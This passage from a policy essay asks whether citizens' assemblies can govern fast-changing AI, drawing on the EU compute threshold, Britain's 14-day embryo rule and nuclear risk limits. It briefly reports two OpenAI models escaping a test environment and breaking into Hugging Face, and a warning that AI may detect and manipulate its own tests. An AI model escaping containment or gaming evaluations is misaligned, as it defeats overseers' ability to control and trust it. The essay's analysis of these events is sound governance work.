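The reasoning training used reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report* between yearly editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the biggest recent gains came from this kind of training rather than from building larger models. Developers also let models do more computing while answering, which the threshold misses because it counts only the operations used in training. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds a third source of ability, distillation, in which a developer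 trains a small model on a larger one's answers.

The threshold also covers models that no longer need strict rules, because as computing gets cheaper, ordinary models pass a number that lawmakers set for the leading models of 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. France and Germany had already asked for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. A higher threshold would exclude some of these models, but it would also miss more models like R1. No single number can fix both problems, so the Commission's power to designate particular models matters.

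The duties have held up much better than the computing threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that trains a dangerous model with a third of the expected computing has just as much reason to guard it. In this report's terms, the threshold is becoming an outgrown definition, but the principle behind it still applies.

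### Why a yearly expert report needed updates

At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared 14 months later, in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists check the early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations then review a full draft.

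By the autumn of 2025 the first edition had fallen behind. In January it had treated reasoning models as a recent development with uncertain implications, but by October millions of people used them daily, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, wrote in the foreword to the October update that significant changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks". That first update covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on managing risks, followed six weeks later, on 25 November (*Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, AAP, 2025).

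Even the updates aged quickly. The October update put the time horizon of the best models at just over two hours, and METR's November 2026 estimate goes up to 27 hours, though on newer tasks. The yearly editions also contain ideas that don't need updating every few months. One is what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma: governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed to harm. New test scores are unlikely to change this dilemma, which is close to Collingridge's.

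The second edition of the International AI Safety Report also saved effort by concentrating on risks from the most capable systems. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a United Nations panel was due to look at the broader questions. The organisers of a citizens' panel could also narrow its question, but this would give them even more influence over what members can discuss.

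### How far the comparison helps

The reply is right that careful work on AI is slow whoever does it. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, opened an inquiry into AI and human rights in July 2025 and reported in September 2026. The inquiry took 14 months, about as long as an average citizens' assembly including its preparation, and the committee held only ten sessions to hear witnesses. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee conceded that "No report can keep pace" with the change AI is causing. It still recommended a new law and a new regulator, presumably because its members thought those recommendations would outlast the report's examples.

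Both main cases also suggest a way to divide the work. A text that is rarely revised can set out the aims and duties, and an annex or update that is revised more often can give the numbers. Citizens could write part of the first text without following every new model. They would need to specify who must update the annex and by when, since Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines.

But the slowness of parliaments is a poor reason to add another slow body. An assembly that had to finish before lawmakers began would add more than a year to a process that already takes about three. Running the two at the same time would avoid the delay. An average assembly, perhaps two, could have finished between the Commission's proposal and the December 2023 deal without holding up the law.

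It is still unclear what the assembly would add. Voters already elect the European Parliament, and the International AI Safety Report already supplies evidence. However, the report makes no policy recommendations, and the dispute over the EU's threshold is only partly about evidence. France and Germany wanted lighter burdens on their companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a group of researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for frontier AI. The two sides disagree about how much risk to accept for the sake of industry, and counting the operations used to train a model will not settle that. A citizens' body might help, but its supporters have to show that it would do so better than elected politicians can, and they cannot show this by comparing speeds.

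Critics also answer that experts and officials can reconvene in days. They are already in their posts, know the subject and have legal powers, whereas the organisers of a dissolved citizens' panel would have to start again with invitations. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The critics are clearly right about this kind of work, and it is hard to see what a citizens' assembly could contribute.

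Officials who can act within days do not always do so. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Board, where national governments coordinate their supervision, met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March.

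The threshold is the clearest example, because the Commission can change it without a new law. By July 2025, experts including Bengio supported revising it. The Commission's research centre published six studies on the rules for general-purpose models that October, including one on the threshold, and an internal note of February 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports. In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a new number. An average citizens' jury, with 12 weeks of preparation, could have met and reported twice in that time.

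## A limit that outlasted the science: the 14-day rule on embryo research

Since 1990, Britain has barred researchers from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. It has kept that limit although laboratories can now do things that were impossible then. By contrast, experts wanted the EU to revise its computing threshold before the duties attached to it had begun. The 14-day rule is probably the best example for people who think a slow body should settle principles and leave the details to others.

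A government-appointed committee that included both experts and lay people proposed the limit, so the case cannot show that a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, would have done as well. It does help explain why some rules last and what happens when a technology catches up with them.

### How a committee arrived at 14 days

In July 1978 Louise Brown was the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm outside the body. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the public was excited at first and then more critical. IVF left clinics with spare embryos, and people disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on them.

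The government set up an inquiry in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. When its report came out two years later, a minister told Parliament that the members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian (Hansard, 1984). The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations, and the public sent 695 letters and submissions. Cavaliere notes that nobody published this evidence or explained how it affected the recommendations.

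Some people thought that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation, while others thought that research should continue for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive. The committee could not reconcile these views, so it asked from what point the law should protect an embryo rather than when an embryo becomes a person. A cut-off date would allow limited research that might improve IVF and explain miscarriages.

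Members considered the fifth day after fertilisation, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, and the eleventh, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, argued for the fourteenth. The primitive streak, a band of cells from which the brain and spinal cord later develop, appears at about that time. This is also the last point at which an embryo can split into twins or two embryos can merge into one, so the number of individuals isn't settled before then. McLaren said that if she had to choose the stage at which "I began being me", she would choose this one.

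An American government board had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, as *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts.

Three members of Warnock's committee opposed all embryo research and refused to endorse this part of the report. Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since an embryo of 15 days hardly differs from one of 13. Cavaliere replies that these critics misunderstood the committee's job, which was to find a settlement that people with opposed moral views could tolerate, not the most consistent philosophical position.

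Parliament passed the law in November 1990, six years after the report. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* (1990) forbids anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days after the day "when the gametes are mixed" (gametes are eggs and sperm), not counting time in storage. The streak is the reason for the limit, but inspectors can count days instead of looking for it. On the committee's advice, Parliament also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license and inspect this research.

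### Why it lasted

The committee had answered a moral question, and later research did not make the answer false. Embryos still form the streak and lose the ability to become twins at about the same age as they did in 1984. Around 2005 a parliamentary committee reviewed the whole Act and found that it had not kept up with technology, medical practice or social attitudes. Yet the same committee thought that Warnock's foundations were "still sound", according to PET's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*. (PET, the Progress Educational Trust, is a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics.)

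The limit was also easy to check. In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, which dates from about 2018, Warnock said the proposal got through Parliament only because it set a definite number of days. She was sure that a limit based on a stage of development would have failed. "Everybody can count up to 14," she said, and everybody can keep a record.

For decades, though, the rule barely restricted scientists. Embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most, according to PET's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*, or about seven, according to Cavaliere. The limit was therefore two to three times as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive. The six-year wait for a law did the rule little harm, because no laboratory could have broken it in the meantime.

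A limit on AI would not have this last advantage. Laboratories could not keep embryos alive for close to 14 days until 2016, 32 years after the Warnock report, so the rule did not start to inconvenience researchers until then. If a committee today set a limit at two to three times the time horizon of the best AI models, and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in about four to six months. The comparison is crude, because keeping embryos alive and completing software tasks are very different achievements, but it suggests that an AI limit would start to inconvenience people almost at once, perhaps before lawmakers had finished writing it.

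### What happened when laboratories reached the limit

In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that they ended the experiments by day 14 to respect the limit. Some scientists and ethicists immediately called for a longer limit, but Warnock hoped that Parliament would keep the rule.

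The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which writes guidelines for the field, relaxed its recommendation that scientists follow the 14-day rule, as PET notes. Its 2021 guidelines called for public engagement on the question, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New report shows public support for extending the 14-day rule*. The relaxed recommendation did not change British law. In 2023 the regulator, the HFEA, asked the government to modernise the Act, and in 2024 it recommended a limit of 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. This limit would be twice as long, but anyone could still check it by counting days.

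The HFEA gave two main reasons: researchers can increasingly sustain embryos for longer, and the research could yield valuable information. Cavaliere had criticised both kinds of argument in 2017. She thought the limit was valuable because it was a compromise, and that changing it without respecting the range of moral views would damage public trust. The first reason has a further problem, because if being able to pass a limit is enough to justify moving it, the limit only works while nobody can reach it. The second reason is stronger, because the benefits of research after day 14 were mostly speculative in 1984 and are now more realistic. Even so, people who object to any embryo research have no more reason to accept 28 days than they had to accept 14.

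Two public dialogues have taken up the question. In the first, 70 people broadly reflective of the British population spent more than 15 hours in activities, online and in person, that included workshops with scientists, ethicists and philosophers (Babraham Institute, 2023). Most of them supported extending or otherwise changing the limit, provided that regulation stayed strong, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*. Some worried that longer research could lead to genetically altered humans. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme on early development, commissioned the dialogue with Sciencewise, a public body that funds such exercises. The initiative's scientists had an interest in the answer, and 70 people is a small group, so the result shows that informed members of the public can accept a longer limit but not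 how many would.

The participants recommended consulting more people from more communities. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine, began a larger review in early 2025. It held community conversations with 135 people, many from groups that medical research tends to overlook. It then brought together more than 100 people for six sessions and 25 hours over about two months, according to the council's *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026). Members considered fictional scenes from three possible futures for the rule. In April 2026, Ipsos, the polling company that ran the summit, told the project's oversight group that similar values had emerged from both parts of the dialogue, as the council's *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting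 5* (2026) reports.

The Council moved the publication of its findings from summer 2026 to autumn. Meanwhile the limit remained at 14 days, so researchers were destroying embryos they could have kept alive longer. PoliticsHome reports that Parliament has updated the Act only once in 35 years.

Ten years after the experiments, nobody has shown that Warnock's committee relied on an outdated premise, but the rule now prevents more research than it used to. Whether to accept that loss is again a moral question, and the public dialogues suggest that people can discuss it without being embryologists. A slow body can settle a principle for a long time, but a change in technology may still be a good reason to reconsider it.

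### A definition that no longer covers everything

Embryo models have challenged the wording of the law more than longer experiments have. Scientists make these models without an egg or sperm, using stem cells, which can develop into many other kinds of cell. The models mimic early stages of human development and could help scientists explain miscarriage and test whether medicines are safe in pregnancy. Britain's rules for embryo research do not cover them.

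The current version of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", apart from mixtures of human and animal material, which it treats separately. This definition is circular and does not settle whether a sufficiently lifelike embryo model counts. Parliament has already had to fix the wording once, because the Act originally counted the days from the mixing of eggs and sperm, which would make no sense for a cloned embryo. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that the count now starts when the process of creating the embryo began.

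Counting days works badly for embryo models even with the new wording. Scientists can start a model at a stage that an embryo reaches only after some days, so its age in the laboratory may be a poor guide to its development. The science has outgrown the definition, and Australia and Britain have responded very differently. Australia treats the models as embryos, which has effectively halted research on them. In Britain, PET and the research network Cambridge Reproduction published a voluntary code of practice for scientists in 2024.

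The Nuffield Council considers the Australian approach disproportionate. It wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, to ban implanting a model in a person or animal for reproduction, and to let regulators try flexible oversight. It also warns that future models might be able to feel pain. McLaren's argument about twins gives little guidance on that, so somebody has to decide which features matter. Starr (2026) reports in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for doing so.

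### Precise and vague principles

The Warnock case supports asking slow deliberative bodies to set principles and leave the technical details to others. The committee set a limit and proposed a regulator, but did not try to choose which experiments should go ahead. If it had listed approved laboratory techniques in 1984, Parliament would have had to revise the list long ago.

However, the 14-day rule is much more precise than most principles. The committee could have asked scientists only to treat embryos with respect. That instruction would never have become outdated, but a scientist could have claimed to follow it while studying an embryo on day 13 or day 40. Whoever interpreted "respect" would have decided when research had to stop. A precise rule keeps that decision with the people who wrote it, but advances in technology may make the rule outdated.

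An old ban that covers too much, as critics say the 14-day limit does, delays useful research. When an old definition covers too little, as with embryo models or the EU's computing threshold, people can do new things without the safeguards lawmakers intended. Someone worried about dangerous AI should be more concerned about rules that cover too little, while someone worried about lost benefits should be more concerned about rules that cover too much.

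Parliament could have reduced both risks with a trigger clause, a provision that requires a set action or a review when a stated event occurs. For example, the Act could have required a public review once any laboratory kept an embryo alive for ten days. That review would have begun in 2016. The regulator did not ask for reform until seven years later.

### The same AI instruction at three levels of detail

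Suppose a citizens' panel wants people to stay in control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. The panel could write its instruction in at least three ways. Some months later, a company releases an agent that finishes in 20 minutes what would take a skilled person a day.

| Level of detail | Instruction | Effect of the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | AI agents must stay under meaningful human control | The words still apply, but companies and regulators can disagree about what they require |
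| Intermediate | A named person must approve any step that people cannot undo, such as sending money. A regulator keeps the list of such steps | The duty still applies, but approvals may become too frequent for careful checking |
| Precise | An agent must stop for a person's approval after every 60 minutes of work | The agent finishes before the first stop, so nobody has to approve anything |

The precise version fails completely, even though it would have been the easiest to check. It limited working time as a stand-in for how much an agent could do unsupervised, but working time is not a good measure of that for the new agent. Lowering the limit to ten minutes would help only until the next fast model is released.

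Under the vague version, a company could argue that a manager who reads a daily summary has meaningful control, while a consumer group could argue that somebody must approve each payment. The panel's wording supports either reading, so a regulator or court would make the choice that the members thought they had made.

The intermediate version does best, because a payment is just as hard to recover when a faster agent sends it. But if the agent requests 200 approvals an hour, the person responsible has 18 seconds for each and may start approving everything. The regulator also gains real power through its list. It would have to decide, for example, whether a public post is reversible if its author can delete it but thousands of people have already read it. Members could limit this power by giving their reason, for instance that people should not suffer lasting harm from a decision nobody made.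 The regulator could then apply that reason to cases the members had not foreseen, much as McLaren's argument explains why the count stops at 14.

The members could add a trigger clause that calls for a new panel if approvers spend less than, say, 30 seconds per request on average. The regulator could change the list in the meantime, as the European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act. But the regulator should not decide alone that convenience now matters more than control, because that would replace the panel's judgment rather than just update its details.

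Organisers could also test a draft before the members vote on it. The Nuffield Council used fictional futures to help people think about embryo research, and an AI panel could do the same with imaginary agents that are faster, cheaper or more numerous than any real one. Members could check whether their wording still did what they wanted, without having to predict which agent will arrive.

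## Deciding how much risk is acceptable: the Sizewell B inquiry and frontier AI

Some defenders of deliberation would have assemblies answer only lasting questions instead of writing rules for AI agents. The main ones are who should decide about a dangerous technology and how much risk everyone else should have to bear. Britain's nuclear safety regulator put figures on that risk in 1988, after a very long public inquiry, and inspectors were still using two of those figures in 2020.

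### How a planning inquiry led to limits on risk

In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, the public body that ran power stations in England and Wales, wanted to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell on the Suffolk coast. The government appointed a planning lawyer, Sir Frank Layfield, to hold a public inquiry. Hearings ran from 11 January 1983 to 7 March 1985, and the government published his report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987), almost two years later. The report filled 3,000 pages and recommended building the reactor, according to The Scientist's *Panel Backs New British Reactor*.

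Parts of the report had aged by then. The Chernobyl reactor exploded 13 months after the hearings closed. In a Commons debate in February 1987, an opponent of Sizewell B called the report "out of date" and complained that the generating board had gone to sleep during the inquiry and failed to foresee rising demand for electricity (Hansard, 1987). The government approved Sizewell B the next month.

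One of Layfield's recommendations lasted much better. He thought that public opinion should underlie any judgment about nuclear risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. He therefore asked the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. A minister told the Lords that it had published a first version on 4 February 1988 as a contribution to public discussion (Hansard (1988)). Michael Barnes QC's inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point then examined the document closely. The revised edition is the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

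Until then, experts had mostly treated the size of industrial risks as their own business. Some thought the figures too difficult for the public, and others thought people only wanted to hear that there was no risk. The regulator disagreed and wrote that final judgments about tolerable risk were "not matters for experts alone", because other people had to bear the risk.

But the people who bore the risk did not choose the numbers. The regulator's director general chaired the working group that wrote the document. Its outside members included a psychologist, a professor of software reliability, the head of the radiation protection board and the chairman of an industrial gas company. By July 1988, only 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments on the first version, according to Hansard (1988).

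A planning inquiry is also more like a court than an assembly chosen by lot. A lawyer hears the applicant and the objectors, then writes the conclusions with help from advisers. Most participants have a stake in the outcome, whereas a lottery also brings in people who have never thought about reactors. As with Warnock's committee, the case cannot show that people chosen by lot would have reached a similar limit.

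### What the regulator decided

The regulator distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to take it more or less as it is.

| Yearly risk of death | What the figure means | Comparison or origin |
|---|---|---|
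| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | The riskier jobs in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from one large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A proposal by Barnes |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

The regulator began with the risks British workers already ran. Few large groups faced more than 1 in 1,000 a year, so it made that the limit for workers and set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000. Between the public's limit and the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further cuts are not reasonably practicable, given their cost. Below that level, the regulator thought costly improvements were not worth demanding, provided the existing precautions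 continued.

Barnes had wanted the limit for the public to be 1 in 100,000. The regulator adopted his figure for new nuclear stations, which it thought could meet that limit, but kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) credits the figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million to a 2020 document from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now inspects British reactors. It gives them as yearly risks per plant, but the Health and Safety Executive meant the yearly risk to one person. The difference matters greatly for AI because a single accident might affect many people.

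### A fixed limit and a changing estimate

An estimate of how much risk a particular plant poses can change without any change in the limit, which expresses how much risk people are willing to bear. In 1988 the regulator put the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, after an allowance for things nobody could calculate. By 1992 engineers could include many of those things, and the regulator judged the chance of a large release to be significantly lower than 1 in 100,000, but it did not change the general limit for the public.

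An AI limit could work the same way. Suppose an assembly decides that AI may add at most one in a million to a person's yearly risk of death. Experts estimate that the models in use add one in ten million, a tenth of the limit. A company then finishes a model that could help amateurs make dangerous pathogens, and the estimate rises a hundredfold to one in a hundred thousand, ten times the limit.

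The members have not changed their limit, but it now rules out a release it would have allowed a week earlier. If they attached a trigger clause to the limit, the company would have to hold the model back until better safeguards brought the estimated risk below one in a million, and a regulator would check the calculation. This could happen within days, without a new assembly.

The members would also have to say what kind of risk they were measuring. In a country of 70 million people, a yearly risk of one in a million to each person means an average of 70 deaths a year. That average could come from dozens of small accidents every year, or from a one-in-a-million chance in any year that everybody dies at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but most people would probably find the second much worse. The Health and Safety Executive considered the total harm that a large accident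 could do, which it called "societal risk", separately from the risk to individuals. An assembly on AI would probably need a limit for each.

### Why nobody can yet apply such a limit to AI

The example assumes that experts can tell a risk of one in ten million from one in a hundred thousand. For reactors, engineers estimate such risks by listing the ways a plant can fail and combining the failure rates of its safety systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together once in a million. One fault can disable several systems, so the engineers correct for that. They found it harder to account for operators misunderstanding what the plant is doing, as happened at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979. The regulator still concluded that good design could keep such unpredictable factors from raising the chance of a large release tenfold or more.

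No agreed method of this kind exists for AI. Much of the danger comes from people who deliberately search for weaknesses, and a trick that gets past one safeguard may well get past the next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic also writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. In February 2026 it reported that showing a model had not passed one of its thresholds already required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

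*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, and they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. These estimates are alarming, and the paper describes a 10% chance as unacceptable under most systems for managing risk. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is about 2% a year, or some 20,000 times one in a million. But the survey's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without killing anyone, so the estimates cannot be compared with a limit on one person's risk of death.

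Companies mostly avoid the problem by using capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain things. These thresholds are easier to test, but they leave out much of what determines the danger, such as how many people want to misuse the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers using risk thresholds to inform decisions only indirectly. The public could choose a tolerable level of risk, and specialists could work out which capabilities would probably exceed it. The specialists would still have to rely on the estimates that nobody can make reliably.

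Members could also decide in advance what a regulator should do when experts disagree about a model's risk. If one team puts the risk at one in ten million and another at one in a thousand, the regulator cannot apply a limit of one in a million without deciding which estimate to use. Members could choose to have the higher figure count until the company disproves it, or to have the regulator follow the majority of experts. This is a judgment about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, and people can make it without estimating the risk or knowing how a model works.

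### Who sets the thresholds now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed commitments on the safety of frontier AI (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They scored each framework on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

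None of the twelve companies stated a risk tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Some companies did say which harms they meant, and those harms differ widely in size.

| Who set it | Harm that counts | How likely is too likely |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear regulator, 1992 | Death of a member of the public | More than 1 in 10,000 a year |
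| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define | "Heightened risk" |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A "foreseeable and material" risk |

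California's law is the only entry on AI that elected politicians wrote. They specified the size of the harm but not its probability, and left large developers to publish their own frameworks for managing the risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers are therefore largely holding companies to limits that the companies chose.

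The companies also change those limits often. Anthropic's policy lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Five are from 2026 and took effect within 20 weeks, less than half the time over which an average assembly meets. Most of the revisions changed details that nobody would want to put to an assembly. For example, version 3.1 clarified what it means for AI to double the rate of progress, and version 3.3 reworded a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

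Version 3.0, of February 2026, made a different kind of change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company now recommends such safeguards for the whole industry but no longer commits to meeting that standard regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it concerns how much danger the rest of the world should accept because companies compete. Under the policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to represent the public benefit, must also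 approve when the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

A limit that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason for this change, and Anthropic thinks that third parties governing all frontier developers would probably be the best arrangement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how the total risk can keep rising, without any single step looking large, when each company compares its new model with its rivals' latest ones. A limit on every developer would also guard against this problem.

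OpenAI has revised its thresholds less often. OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in December of that year as a "living document", and a second version followed in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate document explaining how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU.

OpenAI applied one of these thresholds in August 2026. After a few days of tests on a forthcoming model, Astra, it concluded overnight that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, 25 days after that announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. So a threshold written in advance can keep pace with AI development. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations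 and judged the result itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The new rules may be stricter, since OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, but outsiders still have good reason to worry when a company can rewrite its own limits on reaching them.

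### Which tasks can wait for an assembly

Proposals to give the public a say are still fairly general. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites suggestions that public input should inform thresholds for harms that capability tests do not reveal, such as discrimination, possibly through panels of different interest groups. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits on risks that nobody should run. A red line forbids something outright, so no one has to estimate a small probability. But its wording can become outdated, as the legal definition of an embryo did. The most ambitious idea is a global assembly that would judge how fast the leading companies may develop AI.

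*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Xiyue, proposes a more modest plan. It separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance.

An assembly is best suited to stating values, and slowness is not a handicap for that task. Xiyue gives the example of the French citizens' convention on climate, whose members started from a long-term emissions target and worked out policies while debating who should carry the burden.

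Diagnosing a technical incident, at the other extreme, calls for speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. With Astra, for example, OpenAI confirmed its finding before an assembly could normally have held its first meeting.

Officials must also choose an emergency response quickly, but they need limits that the public has agreed to. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set those limits beforehand. It might decide, for instance, that a regulator may suspend a model for 30 days without a court order but may not read users' private conversations. The members can take their time, provided they finish before the emergency. Nobody knows when it will come, so starting late is a much bigger problem than meeting slowly.

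The last task is to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. A review of how OpenAI handled Astra could take a year and still be useful, even if newer models had replaced Astra by then, because it would examine the company's conduct. The reviewers would need to know which rules applied at the time. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing earlier versions of its rules and a log of changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and without a log of changes outsiders can hardly tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

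The division is sensible, but the tasks overlap more than the essay implies. Whoever diagnoses an incident has to decide how serious it is, and a regulator who calls a break-in minor may never trigger the emergency powers that the members approved. The members could reduce this problem by defining in advance which events count, as California's law does with its threshold of 50 deaths.

### Whether the questions about values stay the same

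All this assumes that the public's answers will still fit when AI is much more capable. The nuclear case gives some support for that assumption, since two of the figures were in use more than 30 years after the regulator first published its document. But the document also contains several reasons to doubt the assumption.

People tolerate a risk to gain something, so how much they accept should depend on what they gain. A panel that had accepted a risk of one in a million might reasonably accept more if AI systems began to cure common cancers, or less if the profits went to a few companies while many people lost their jobs. Neither change would mean that its first answer was wrong.

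The risks used for comparison also change. The regulator justified the limit of 1 in 10,000 partly by comparing it with the risk of dying on the roads, and British roads have become much safer since 1992. The same reasoning would give a stricter limit today. The regulator also adopted the tougher benchmark for new reactors partly because they could meet it. Its judgment about values therefore always depended partly on facts.

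More capable AI can also raise questions that a limit on deaths does not cover. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. People could lose control of important decisions gradually, without any accident that a regulator could count. If an assembly had only set a limit on the yearly risk of death, its decision would not cover this loss of control, and somebody would have to ask the public again.

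OpenAI wants these to be "evolving limits", with proof at each new threshold that safeguards are sufficient. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because the nuclear regulator also revised its document without making its limits meaningless. But the regulator had published exact figures, invited comments and explained why it rejected some of Barnes's proposals. OpenAI's two principles contain no figures, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken them.

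People will therefore keep having to decide how much risk to accept, and their answer may need to change. A rule about who may change it looks more durable. An assembly could require, for example, that only a parliament may raise the limit, after a public hearing, and that a company may never raise its own. That rule would apply equally to a limit of one in a million or one in a thousand, and the assembly's members could write it without knowing anything about the next model.

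## Whether the public's answers last: repeated dialogues and surveys on AI

The nuclear regulator's risk figures lasted for decades, but officials rather than the public chose them. If assemblies are to answer only lasting questions, the public's answers have to last too. A judgment about acceptable risk would become outdated as fast as a list of what models can do if people changed their minds about AI as quickly as companies improve it. Researchers can test whether answers last by asking the same question again later.

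### The Global Dialogues

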